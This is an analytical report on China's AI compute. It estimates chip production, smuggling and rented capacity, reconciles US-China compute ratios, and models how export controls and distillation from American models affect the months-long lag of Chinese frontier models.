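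SMIC has made up for some of this by processing more wafers. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast capacity for advanced chips of 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Huawei's AI processors would need at most 20,000 wafers a month. Huawei has also drawn on more than two million processors that TSMC made for it despite the controls. Those count towards China's stock of processors but don't indicate how many its factories can make in future.

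Memory now limits the production of AI chips more than processors do. Each chip needs several stacks of HBM, and only about 16 per cent of Huawei's AI chips this year used Chinese-made stacks, according to 80,000 Hours. The rest use stockpiled or smuggled memory, or slower substitutes. CXMT, the Chinese company trying to fill the gap, has started making HBM3, a generation that South Korean suppliers began shipping in 2022. Only a fifth of its output is usable, according to the Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. Doubling processor output would therefore not double the number of finished chips.

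Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates 4 per cent using deliberately generous assumptions, including two million Huawei chips this year. It projects that the share will fall to 2 per cent in 2027 even if Huawei doubles its production, because Nvidia's output is growing faster. An earlier IFP estimate, quoted by the Hudson Institute, is lower still, at 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents from Huawei against 6.89 million from the United States (roughly 0.2 to 0.4 million H100-equivalents against 17 million).

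Tom's Hardware, drawing on the Financial Times, expects Huawei to make 1.6 million chips this year. If each is equivalent to half an H100, that would be 0.8 million H100-equivalents, twice the upper end of IFP's range. The sources may be counting different things. A 910C contains two processors, so a count of processors is up to double a count of finished chips.

Huawei said in February that its Ascend chips had overtaken Nvidia's in sales within China. This is compatible with the 4 per cent figure, because Nvidia can sell very little in China but sells huge amounts elsewhere.

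Huawei's announced chips are unlikely to change the comparison soon. Epoch estimates that the current Ascend 950 has about half the performance of Nvidia's H100, and expects Nvidia's best chip next year to have 17.5 times the performance of Huawei's best on paper. Huawei has brought forward the launch of the Ascend 960DT, a chip designed for training, by three quarters to early 2027. The earlier launch helps only to the extent that Huawei can get memory for the chips.

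### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90 per cent confidence that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Court cases and investigative reporting document nearly 300,000, which is close to the lower bound.

Epoch says that the documented amount of smuggled chips equals about a quarter of what China obtained legally or made itself, which implies about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from those two sources. Smuggled chips would then make up 35 per cent of the total at Epoch's median estimate, 19 per cent at its low estimate and 57 per cent at its high estimate. IFP's share, as Hindustan Times reports it, is lower, at a fifth. But IFP's total of 4.6 million is more recent and includes rented chips. A fifth of that total is about 0.9 million, which is more than Epoch's median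 estimate of smuggled chips.

Trade records support the view that smuggling is substantial. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The $3.2 billion difference would have bought about 73,000 H100s at their original price of about $44,000 each. However, these records cover only one route and do little to narrow the range.

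### Rented compute

Estimates of the share of China's compute that is rented seem badly inconsistent. In April 2026 ChinaTalk put it at more than a third. IFP's October figures imply 22 per cent, which Hindustan Times rounds to "nearly a quarter". In November ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* used a new model and gave roughly a fifth.

Converting the shares to chip counts removes most of the disagreement. ChinaTalk's April total was about 2.7 million, and a third of that is 0.9 million. Its November article puts the rented chips at roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. If that is a fifth of the total, the total is about six million.

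| Estimate | Rented (millions) | Total (millions) | Rented share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | over 0.9 | 2.7 | over a third |
| IFP, October 2026 | 1.0 | 4.6 | 22% |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | 1.2 | about 6 | about a fifth |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026, large clusters only | 1.2 | about 3.6 | a third |

The estimates of rented chips differ by a third at most, while the total more than doubles. Part of that increase is real growth between April and November, and part is disagreement about how many chips China has at home. The number of rented chips is the safer figure for predicting what a rule on rentals would do.

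The April figure may have been somewhat high. ChinaTalk counts, from Epoch's data, about 0.7 million H100-equivalents added between January and October at sites in Johor, Malaysia, and Batam, Indonesia, whose tenants are probably Chinese. Subtracting that from 1.2 million leaves only 0.5 million at the start of the year.

The supply of chips for hire sets a rough ceiling on how much compute Chinese companies can rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* starts with the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. It subtracts sales to China, sales to companies that offer no cloud services, and the compute set aside for American frontier laboratories, which leaves about nine million available to rent. Chinese companies would be using 11 to 13 per cent of that.

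IFP expected rented compute to reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027 and to account for 43 per cent of the growth in China's total. That forecast predates the November rule on rentals.

### Adding them up

The table combines these figures into a total for late 2026, in millions of H100-equivalents.

| Source | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and domestic chips up to 2025 | 1.0–1.5 | Implied by Epoch's smuggling study |
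| Huawei chips made in 2026 | 0.2–0.7 | IFP's low figure; 4% of US output as a ceiling |
| Other Chinese-designed chips, 2026 | 0.3–0.7 | 1.9 million chips, each worth between an H20 and an Ascend 910B |
| Nvidia graphics cards, 2026 | 0.1–0.3 | About a million cards at 0.1 to 0.3 each |
| Smuggled chips up to 2025 | 0.3–1.6 | Epoch's 90% range |
| Rented compute | 0.9–1.2 | ChinaTalk and IFP |
| **Total** | **2.8–6.0** | |

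The figure of 1.9 million other chips comes from subtracting Huawei's 1.6 million from the 3.5 million in Tom's Hardware's forecast. The value of these other chips is an assumption. About a million of the 3.5 million are made overseas for Chinese designers.

The six estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. If their errors are independent, the usual way to combine them is to square half the width of each range, add the squares and take the square root. This gives about 0.8 million on either side of the midpoint, or 3.6 to 5.2 million. IFP's 4.6 million is inside this range, and ChinaTalk's implied six million is outside it. Smuggling contributes about two-thirds of the uncertainty, so better evidence about it would improve the estimate of the total more than better evidence about anything else.

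ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* works backwards from use. It estimates that China's AI companies would need 2.8 million for their known workloads, close to the 2.7 million from counting chips. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent, because ChinaTalk's author had seen the chip-based figure, published a day earlier, and admits to a good deal of guesswork.

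### Why the total misleads

Only part of this compute can train a frontier model. Chips training a model together must constantly exchange results, so a slow connection leaves them waiting for each other. Nvidia's connection moves up to 900 gigabytes a second per H100, while the common PCIe 4.0 standard moves 64. Huawei has built a connection for its large systems that is faster than PCIe 4.0, but Blablová and Rahman put it at less than half the speed of Nvidia's.

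Many chips are also in clusters too small for frontier training. ChinaTalk counts only chips in clusters of more than 2,000, which cuts its total from about six million chips to about 3.6 million. Rented chips matter more under this test because they tend to be in much larger clusters than domestic ones.

Software problems also make Huawei's chips harder to use. Developers complain of crashes and poor documentation, and by mid-2025 Huawei had disclosed training runs on only several thousand of its chips. These problems help explain why Chinese companies have preferred Nvidia's chips for training, though that is starting to change under pressure. Alibaba's chief executive says the new restrictions will push the company to train its Qwen models more on chips from its subsidiary T-Head, according to Hindustan Times.

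The age of the chips also matters. In December 2025 the Institute for Progress found that earlier generations of chips had been used for frontier training for roughly four years. If that pattern holds, the H800s that Chinese companies bought in 2023 will drop out of frontier training in about 2027, though they can still run models for users after that.

Rival companies then split what remains. If, for illustration, 60 per cent of 4.6 million H100-equivalents were in large enough clusters, half of those served users, and six developers shared the other half equally, each developer would have 230,000 for training and experiments. A country with half the total compute could train a larger model if one company held all of it.

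American compute is also divided among companies. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, 2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than four million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Anthropic probably had over a million. Even if Anthropic used half of that to serve customers, the rest would be more than twice each Chinese developer's share in the example.

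### What the 16-to-1 ratio compares

IFP estimates that the United States has 16 times as much compute as China, but sources differ on what the estimate covers. ServerNews describes it as an advantage in computing capacity for training AI. 80,000 Hours doesn't limit it to training and says that the United States has "roughly 16 times China's AI computing power".

The second version cannot be true of the two countries' stocks. Sixteen times 4.6 million is about 74 million H100-equivalents, but You's estimate of the world total was around 20 million in May 2026. Adding all 17 million that IFP expected from American production in 2026 brings the total to only 37 million, half of what the ratio would require.

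Other published ratios compare different things. Tao cites Epoch estimates that the United States has about 70 per cent of the world's AI compute and China 15 per cent, a ratio of nearly five to one. She also cites the research organisation RAND for a ratio of up to ten to one in high-performance clusters. 80,000 Hours gives a ratio of about 50 to one for new production.

| What is compared | US to China |
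|---|---|
| Installed compute | about 5 to 1 |
| High-performance clusters | up to 10 to 1 |
| Training compute | about 16 to 1 |
| Annual production of AI compute | about 50 to 1 |

The ratio of 16 fits with the others in this series if it measures training compute, which is how *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) describes it. A fivefold American lead in installed compute becomes a 16-fold lead in training compute if American developers use about three times as large a share of their country's chips for training as Chinese developers do. That is plausible, because many Chinese chips are in small clusters or suited mainly to serving users.

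The one-sixteenth ratio is harder to reconcile with the evidence if it compares the leading laboratory on each side. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* gives Google DeepMind between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with OpenAI perhaps slightly ahead. One-sixteenth of that is roughly 60,000 to 160,000. Some of the smaller Chinese laboratories may have had about that much, but it is too little for the largest companies. Tencent's lease with Oracle, which Oracle cancelled in November, would have covered 100,000 chips on its own.

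IFP's ratio of 16 is therefore best read as a comparison of national training capacity. It is more relevant to how far apart the countries' best models should be, while the five-to-one ratio is a better guide to how many users each country's companies can serve.

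## Turning a compute gap into months, and explaining why the real lag is shorter

A country with a sixteenth of the leader's training compute is behind by however long the leader took to multiply its compute by 16. If the leader's compute doubled every year, the lag would be four years. AI developers have increased their compute much faster, so the lag is shorter. Estimating it mostly requires finding the right growth rate.

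Chips are only part of that growth. Better algorithms and cleaner data let the same chips produce a stronger model, so analysts use effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A laboratory that doubles its chips and finds a training method that reaches the same result with half the computation has four times the effective compute.

### The formula

Suppose the leader's effective compute grows by a factor *g* each year. The follower has 1/*R* of the leader's chips but gets *m* times as much out of each one, so its effective compute is *m/R* of the leader's. The leader had that amount *T* years ago, where

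*g*^*T* = *R/m*.

Taking logarithms of both sides and converting years to months gives

lag in months = 12 × ln(*R/m*) ÷ ln(*g*).

For example, if *R* = 16, *m* = 1 and *g* = 15, the lag is 12 × 2.77 ÷ 2.71 = 12.3 months. The table shows how the lag changes with the growth rate when *R* stays at 16.

| Yearly growth in effective compute (*g*) | Lag if *m* = 1 | Lag if *m* = 4 | Value of *m* that gives 6.5 months |
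|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20.7 months | 10.3 months | 6.7 |
| 13 | 13.0 months | 6.5 months | 4.0 |
| 15 | 12.3 months | 6.1 months | 3.7 |
| 30 | 9.8 months | 4.9 months | 2.5 |

The first row counts chips alone. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that training compute for the most notable models has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year since 2010, which would make the lag almost 24 months. The other rows add better algorithms. If chips grow fivefold a year and efficiency grows threefold, *g* = 15. If efficiency grows sixfold, *g* = 30. Algorithmic progress is much harder to measure than chips, because analysts must infer it from how much compute successive models needed for the same score. This is the main reason people who agree on the number of chips can disagree by many months about the lag.

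The lag depends only weakly on the size of the gap. At *g* = 13, doubling *R* adds 3.2 months, whether the ratio goes from 2 to 4 or from 16 to 32, and doubling *m* removes 3.2 months. Miscounting Chinese compute by a factor of two therefore changes the estimated lag by only 3.2 months.

The backward-looking lag should use the leader's growth rate in the formula, and the forward-looking lag should use the follower's. If *R/m* is 4 and the leader grows thirteenfold a year, the backward lag is 6.5 months. If a chip shortage holds the follower to eightfold growth, it needs 8 months to reach where the leader is today. Because the leader is growing faster, a year later *R/m* has risen to 6.5 and the backward lag to almost nine months. scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the forward version depends on guesses about future compute, talent and how much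 AI will speed up its own development.

### How the Institute for Progress reached 13 months

The best-known estimate of this kind is IFP's. According to ChinaTalk, IFP started from the ratio of 16, looked at how capabilities have scaled with compute in the past, and concluded that the advantage in compute alone should give the United States a lead of about 13 months. In the formula that corresponds to a *g* of about 13. (That both numbers are 13 is a coincidence.)

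Heffernan reports that IFP used the Epoch Capabilities Index for this step. That suggests one can reach the same answer by estimating how many index points each doubling of compute adds, then dividing by the rate at which the frontier gains points, instead of assuming a growth rate for effective compute. At Epoch AI's figure of 14 points a year, the frontier gains about 15 points in 13 months. A factor of 16 in compute is four doublings, so each doubling corresponds to 3.8 points.

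The two routes agree if the index rises by the same amount with every doubling of effective compute. At 3.8 points per doubling, a frontier that gains 14 points a year doubles its effective compute 3.7 times a year, a 13-fold increase. If chips contribute fivefold growth, algorithms contribute the remaining 2.6-fold, which is a fairly ordinary assumption. IFP's 13 months is a reasonable central figure, though a different view of algorithmic progress could support 10 months or 20.

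Both routes also assume steady growth, but Epoch AI finds that progress on its index sped up by 90 per cent in April 2024. At the earlier pace of about seven points a year, the same 15-point gap would have equalled about 25 months. A given shortage of chips delays the follower by fewer months when the whole field moves faster, even though the follower's models are just as far behind in ability. So a fall in the measured lag between 2023 and 2026 doesn't by itself mean that China has narrowed the gap in ability.

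### Whether 16 is the right ratio

The formula also assumes that ability depends only on effective compute, and that *R* describes the compute used to train the models being compared. IFP's ratio describes national training capacity, but a single company trains each model, and a country short of chips can still concentrate many of them on one run. Heim made this argument in April 2025 in *Chinese AI Will Match America's*. He expected Chinese models to match American ones that year despite America's far larger stock of chips, which he thought would matter more for deploying AI across the economy. Chinese models did not catch up on Epoch AI's index, but he was right that a country's total compute is an imperfect guide to how good its best model is.

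Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives evidence that training compute and model quality are only loosely connected. The best model in each country has not always used the most compute, and some of the models that used the most, such as xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, were probably inefficient for their size.

The essay uses a tenfold gap between frontier companies and "compute-poor" ones. At *g* = 13, a tenfold gap equals 10.8 months. The fivefold ratio of installed compute would give 7.5 months, so close to the observed lag that there would be almost nothing left to explain. The ratio of 16 suits training better, but the claim that distillation or ingenuity has closed half of China's gap depends heavily on that ratio.

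### The missing six and a half months

The observed lag is much shorter than 13 months. 80,000 Hours puts it at six and a half months across dozens of tests, close to the estimate of six months for publicly released models in 2026. The formula gives 6.5 months if *m* = 4, meaning that Chinese developers somehow get four times as much from each chip as their American rivals. (Four is the square root of 16. Halving the lag always means taking the square root of the ratio.)

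Nobody has measured *m*. It is chosen to make the formula fit, so it includes any errors in *R*, *g* and the observed lag as well as any real advantage. The lag seems to be eight to ten months on private tests, which lowers the required value to between 1.9 and 2.9. ChinaTalk adds two months to Epoch's seven because American laboratories hold back their strongest models for longer, and at nine months *m* would be 2.3. Some of the apparent fourfold advantage may therefore come from practice for public benchmarks and late American release dates.

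The remainder probably has several causes. Their combined effect is the product of their efficiency factors, or the sum of their effects in months. If distillation made Chinese developers 2.5 times as efficient and everything else together made them 1.6 times as efficient, they would be 4 times as efficient overall. Distillation would then account for 4.3 months and everything else for 2.2. Some causes may also lower efficiency. If Huawei's difficult software reduced Chinese developers' efficiency by a third, the other causes would have to raise it by a factor of 6 to reach the same total.

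### How distillation saves compute

In distillation, a "student" model trains on the outputs of another model, usually called the teacher. In the simplest form, developers collect the teacher's answers to many questions, including its intermediate steps if they can get them, and train the student to predict those answers word by word.

Distillation saves compute because of how developers now build the strongest models. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that American companies use more than half of their compute on reinforcement learning (training a model on its own successful attempts) and related methods, up from a twentieth in early 2024. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, the developer also uses compute on the 999 that fail. A follower who obtains the successful one can train on it directly. CNAS, a Washington research institute, adds (2026)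 that distillation spares the Chinese laboratories' own compute because the teacher model runs on someone else's chips.

Distillation cannot replace all of this work. Nathan Lambert, whom Epoch AI cites, argues that a model usually needs its own large-scale reinforcement learning to reason well across many kinds of tasks, because it has to learn from its own mistakes. A lab that distils still needs the software, practice tasks and many chips for that stage.

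### What the R1 experiments measure

IFP calibrated its estimate of the saving on evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments with R1. DeepSeek used R1 as the teacher and several of Alibaba's smaller Qwen models as students. One student trained on 800,000 examples from R1, and its score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent, according to the Hindustan Times article. Epoch AI compares students of different sizes on AIME and MATH, which contain competition mathematics problems, and on GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions.

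| Model | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student with 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student with 7 billion parameters | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student with 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The efficiency gain from distillation is the pretraining compute an ordinary model would need to match a student's score, divided by the amount the student used. This ratio can stand in for *m*, but it varies enormously between tests. Epoch finds that distillation cut the required compute by several times on GPQA and by multiple orders of magnitude on MATH. Calibrating on GPQA would give something like IFP's factor of four, while calibrating on MATH would imply that distillation more than closes a sixteenfold gap, which is plainly false of the models as a whole.

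There is less evidence from broader sets of tests, but it is more relevant. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training text. Distillation was only one part of its training, so Epoch treats sixfold as an upper bound on the efficiency gain from distillation in that case. OpenAI distils its "mini" models from its larger ones, and they plausibly have several times fewer parameters. Human judges preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 per cent of the time, but the small models do noticeably worse on questions that require a lot of factual knowledge. Epoch tentatively concludes that distillation can yield a "several-fold" gain in efficiency across a broad range of tasks, which is probably not enough to make up for a tenfold gap in compute.

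None of these cases closely resembles a Chinese laboratory distilling an American rival's model. DeepSeek and OpenAI distilled their own models, with full access to the teacher's reasoning, to make small, cheap students. A laboratory that distils Claude into its flagship model sees less of the reasoning and wants a student about as strong as the teacher, so its gain could well be smaller. IFP's figure of 6.5 months is a careful guess, because the data available to estimate that gain are poor.

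### How much Chinese laboratories distil

The amount of distillation is better documented than its effect. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 16 million interactions with its models for distillation, according to Toner's (2026) testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee. In September Anthropic reported that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages in five months, according to Hindustan Times. 80,000 Hours attributes more than 151 million of those messages to Alibaba, over three months.

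These numbers are large compared with what the experiments needed. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples are a twentieth of the February total. Epoch estimates that distilling R1 takes about four billion tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words), and that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. Lambert thought this was enough to "meaningfully improve" a model's later training.

But a count of messages is weak evidence of how much a company gained, since one programming task can take hundreds of exchanges. Lambert's *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published in Interconnects, calls the benefits "very jagged": a laboratory weak in some area can improve quickly by distilling from the leader, while much other use is routine work such as cleaning up data the laboratory already has.

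The companies that took the most data did not always have the best models. According to ChinaTalk, MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of the 16 million interactions in February, leaving about three million for DeepSeek and Moonshot together. Yet in April, Moonshot had the highest-scoring Chinese model on Epoch's index. Three million well-chosen examples may be enough. If so, the size of a campaign is a poor measure of its value, and the jump from 16 million to 180 million does not show that Chinese developers became eleven times as dependent on American models.

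### Published methods and second-hand data

Chinese developers also copy methods from published papers, learn them from researchers who change jobs, or infer how a rival's product was built. This can be quick. Epoch AI notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Several laboratories released their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1.

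The formula already includes most of this copying, so copying is not a further reason why *m* is 4. Setting *m* = 1 assumes that the follower uses the leader's algorithms as soon as the leader does. If Chinese developers adopted each improvement six months late, and algorithms improved 2.6-fold a year, *m* would be about 0.62 and the predicted lag would rise from 13 months to 15. Copying methods keeps *m* from falling much below 1, but a follower needs something that the leader lacks to raise it above 1.

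One such thing is knowledge of what failed. Laboratories use most of their compute for experiments, and a follower who knows which approach worked can skip some of them. Suppose the leader uses a fifth of its training compute for final runs and the follower uses two-fifths. The follower then gets twice as much final training from each unit of compute, so *m* = 2 and the lag shrinks by 3.2 months. The real reduction is probably smaller, since Epoch finds that MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more compute for experiments than for final runs.

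Waiting also makes data cheaper. Frontier laboratories pay a premium for new datasets and for training environments, which are practice tasks with automatic scoring, such as a faulty program together with the tests that a repaired version must pass. According to ChinaTalk, sellers often offer the same products more widely and at much lower prices some months later. ChinaTalk therefore suggests that the total benefit of following is probably somewhat more than IFP's 6.5 months. That may be right, but cheaper data mainly saves money, which a laboratory that cannot legally buy the best chips can't easily turn into compute. No one has published an estimate of how many months these purchases save.

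### Talent and homegrown efficiency

80,000 Hours says that more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China, and that a growing number are staying there to work. This helps explain why China, rather than another country with money and limited access to chips, is only a few months behind the frontier.

It is weaker evidence that Chinese laboratories get more from a chip than American ones. Many of these researchers work in the United States, and Epoch AI reports that the vast majority of Chinese researchers who go to American institutions tend to stay. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for price differences. If American laboratories have the stronger teams on average, talent lowers *m*.

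Homegrown efficiency is a more plausible explanation for the shorter lag. Kyle Chan, who testified to a House committee in April, describes how scarce compute pushed Chinese developers towards methods that use less of it. His *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026) presents distillation as another way of coping with the same scarcity. DeepSeek's inventions include two examples of more efficient methods. Multi-head latent attention saves memory by compressing the information a model stores about the text it has already processed. Group relative policy optimisation, used in reinforcement learning, scores each of a model's attempts at a problem against its other attempts, so no second model is needed to judge them. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* makes the stronger claim that Chinese laboratories lead the world in efficiency research.

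But DeepSeek published both methods, and American laboratories read the same papers. Once they adopt an idea, it raises effective compute on both sides and leaves *m* unchanged. A sudden breakthrough abroad would make *m* jump, but the advantage would last only until others copied the method. Epoch's essay also argues that laboratories with more chips can test more ideas, and that many of the most important ones, including reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google. To keep a fourfold advantage from homegrown methods, Chinese developers would have to keep finding such savings faster than Americans can copy them. That is possible, but there is no sign of it so far.

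### How much of the factor is distillation

By this reasoning, distillation is the strongest single explanation, because it favours followers, who have a stronger model to learn from, over the laboratory with the best model, which does not. IFP attributes the whole 6.5 months to distillation. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, quoted in Hindustan Times, similarly estimates that without distillation a gap of three to six months could almost double.

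However, IFP subtracts 6.5 months for distillation from 13 and gets exactly the observed lag, which is suspiciously neat. For this to hold, saved experiments, cheap data and efficient methods must shorten the lag by as much as hard-to-use domestic chips and late adoption lengthen it. They might, but nobody has shown this. If "several-fold" means a factor of two to four, distillation shortens the lag by 3.2 to 6.5 months at *g* = 13, which puts IFP's figure at the top of the range.

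A steady lag doesn't show how much distillation contributes, because the formula gives a constant lag whenever *R*, *m* and *g* are constant, whatever *m* consists of. Some advocates nevertheless cite the steadiness as evidence that the effect is large. The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* says that Chinese models have stayed a few months behind since early 2025, and that a regular cycle of distilling and releasing explains this better than independent innovation does. Epoch AI guesses instead that the capability gap has been stable because the compute gap has been stable.

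Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also have an interest in the answer, because they compete with the companies they accuse. According to AI Under Heaven, Anthropic wants Congress to make industrial-scale distillation illegal. In a policy essay on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic attributes the closeness of Chinese models to talent, loopholes in the export controls and distillation, but doesn't say how much each contributes. Its server logs are good evidence of how many messages it received, but they can't show what a rival did with the responses.

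Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress, as Ahmed notes, and China's embassy called accusations against Moonshot "entirely unfounded", according to Heffernan. Fudan University has published a rebuttal arguing that American companies are recasting a widely accepted technique as theft. The Jamestown Foundation, which is not a competitor, found Chinese research papers that describe distillation for military uses, which is evidence that Chinese researchers do distil. How much distillation contributes to the laboratories' progress remains an open question.

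Comparing laboratories that distil with laboratories that don't would help show how much distillation matters. Interconnected, a technology blog, argues that some Chinese laboratories distil because they lack data of their own, "but certainly not all". ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has reportedly banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. One account says he wanted to avoid trouble with the White House, and another says he thought ByteDance could never surpass Claude by copying it. If ByteDance's future models keep pace with those of its Chinese rivals, distillation matters less than IFP thinks. However, ByteDance is also one of the largest Chinese users of rented chips and has plenty of data from its own apps, which will make the effect of distillation hard to isolate.

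Distillation is also partly a response to the chip shortage. A former ByteDance researcher told AI Under Heaven that scarce chips and a lack of good data led some laboratories to distil from Claude instead of building their own infrastructure. So *m* depends partly on *R*. With more chips, these laboratories might distil less, and the lag would then shrink by less than the formula gives with a fixed *m*.

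A better test may come from the American companies' new defences. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and have got better at detecting distillation campaigns. Anthropic says its measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, at a possible cost of 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue. OpenAI says its own testers' success at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 per cent to under 1 per cent. Both companies' figures are self-reported, and Anthropic expects the effect to weaken as distillers adapt.

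Even if the figure is accurate, cutting the data by 90 per cent would not necessarily cut the benefit by 90 per cent. A tenth of 180 million messages is 18 million, more than Anthropic reported in February, and a hundredth is 1.8 million, twice the number of examples in DeepSeek's experiment. The content of the remaining messages may matter more than their number, and Chinese laboratories keep the data they collected earlier.

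If the defences hold and IFP is right, the lag should grow towards 13 months as Chinese laboratories release models trained without fresh American data. The nine-month lag that Ahmed mentions as a possibility would correspond to *m* falling from 4 to about 2.3. He also reports that in November 2026 the best Chinese model scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index, against 65 for the best American one. That gap is too recent to be conclusive, because Artificial Analysis had just changed its method and the American companies had just released much stronger models. The rule on rented chips took effect the same month, so any later widening of the lag could come from lost compute as well as lost data.

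## Separating the effect of the controls from other causes of the lag

The delay caused by the export controls is the observed lag of Chinese models, about six months, minus the lag they would have today had the United States never imposed the controls. Nobody can observe the lag without controls, so analysts have to estimate it from comparisons and assumptions.

Chinese developers would probably have trailed even without export controls, so the observed lag does not measure the delay the controls caused. Most of them started later, they earn far less from their models, and they would have had to compete with richer American buyers for the same chips.

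The counterfactual also needs a starting date. Only the Dutch company ASML makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips, and from 2018 the United States pressed the Netherlands to stop their sale to China. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) argues that SMIC would otherwise have received its first machine in 2019 and would probably have become the largest maker of advanced AI chips after TSMC. Western chipmakers, expecting lower profits, would then have invested less. It is hard to say how many chips China or the United States would have in that world. The estimates below remove only the rules made since October 2022, which is more manageable.

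### How long a control takes to act

A ban on chip sales does not affect models already in training. A laboratory typically needs 6 to 12 months to obtain and install new chips, and another 6 to 18 months to develop a model on them. The first effects on new models therefore appear after roughly one to two years, and occasionally later. Users may notice a shortage sooner, because a company can use new chips to answer requests as soon as it installs them.

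The October 2022 rule took longer than this because Chinese companies had stockpiles and could still buy chips nearly as good as the banned ones. CSIS reports that High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns DeepSeek, had more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022. For another year, companies could legally buy the A800 and H800. The Information, cited by CSIS, reported that these were so close to the originals that there was almost no demand for large-scale smuggling.

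The ban on the best chips therefore took effect in practice only after the government tightened the rule in October 2023. With a lag of one to two years, its first effects on new models would appear between late 2024 and late 2025. DeepSeek released V3 and R1 near the start of that window, and says it trained V3 on H800s. CSIS accordingly treats DeepSeek's success as largely a delayed result of the flawed first rule.

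Chips remain useful for years after sales stop. The Institute for Progress found in December 2025 that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still relied mainly on Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H800.

Equipment controls take longer than chip controls to affect models. SMIC was visibly struggling without EUV machines by about 2023, four years after the blocked sale. A factory has to install its machines and raise its yield before it can supply many chips, and laboratories then need their usual year or two to turn those chips into models. On that timetable, an equipment rule made in 2025 would begin to affect models in about 2030. The lag in 2026 therefore reflects much of the effect of the chip controls but little of the effect of the recent equipment controls.

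### Before and after October 2022

The data on national lags start in 2023, so there is no comparable figure from before the controls to measure the later lag against.

The nearest substitute for a lag measured without export controls is the 14-month lag behind GPT-4, from March 2023 to May 2024. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, two months before the first rule, and for most of the lag Chinese laboratories could buy H800s or had only recently lost access to them. The lag therefore mostly measures the American head start, and it suggests that Chinese developers were far behind before a chip shortage could have had much effect.

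The lag has since shrunk while the controls tightened, and in 2026 it peaked at 7.7 months. This does not show that the controls helped China, because the gap in ability has hardly changed. The American frontier sped up from about seven points a year on Epoch's index to about 14. At those rates, the earlier 14-month lag was worth 14 × 7 ÷ 12 = 8.2 points, and the 7.7-month lag is worth 7.7 × 14 ÷ 12 = 9.0.

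A stable gap could mean that the controls had little effect, or that they cancelled out a catch-up that would have happened without them. Several Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, were new in 2023, and new companies often improve quickly as they gain experience. Distillation also became more useful in the same years. A comparison over time can't separate these influences from the effect of the controls, because they all changed together.

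### Money, people and the competition for chips

Differences in revenue are easier to measure. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. Exame's *OpenAI e Anthropic faturam 10 vezes mais que todas as IAs chinesas* (2026) reports a similar result from the research firm Rhodium Group, which puts annualised revenue at $40 billion for OpenAI and $65 billion for Anthropic.

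That comparison overstates China's disadvantage. ByteDance and Alibaba account for more than half of the Chinese total, and their figures mostly cover sales of model access to other businesses, according to 张 in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*. Both can also pay for chips with revenue from advertising or online shopping.

Infrastructure spending is a better guide to how many chips Chinese companies could afford. Rhodium estimates it at $139 billion in China in 2026, against about $800 billion for data centres in the United States, according to 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026). The American figure is about 5.8 times as large.

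In 2025, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu could have paid for many more chips than they could legally get, but by 2026 a large further purchase would have required borrowing or new investors. In the first half of 2025, the three companies together had 170 billion yuan (about $25 billion) left over after their investments, enough to buy nearly 580,000 H100s at $44,000 each. A year later, their combined free cash flow was minus 16 billion yuan.

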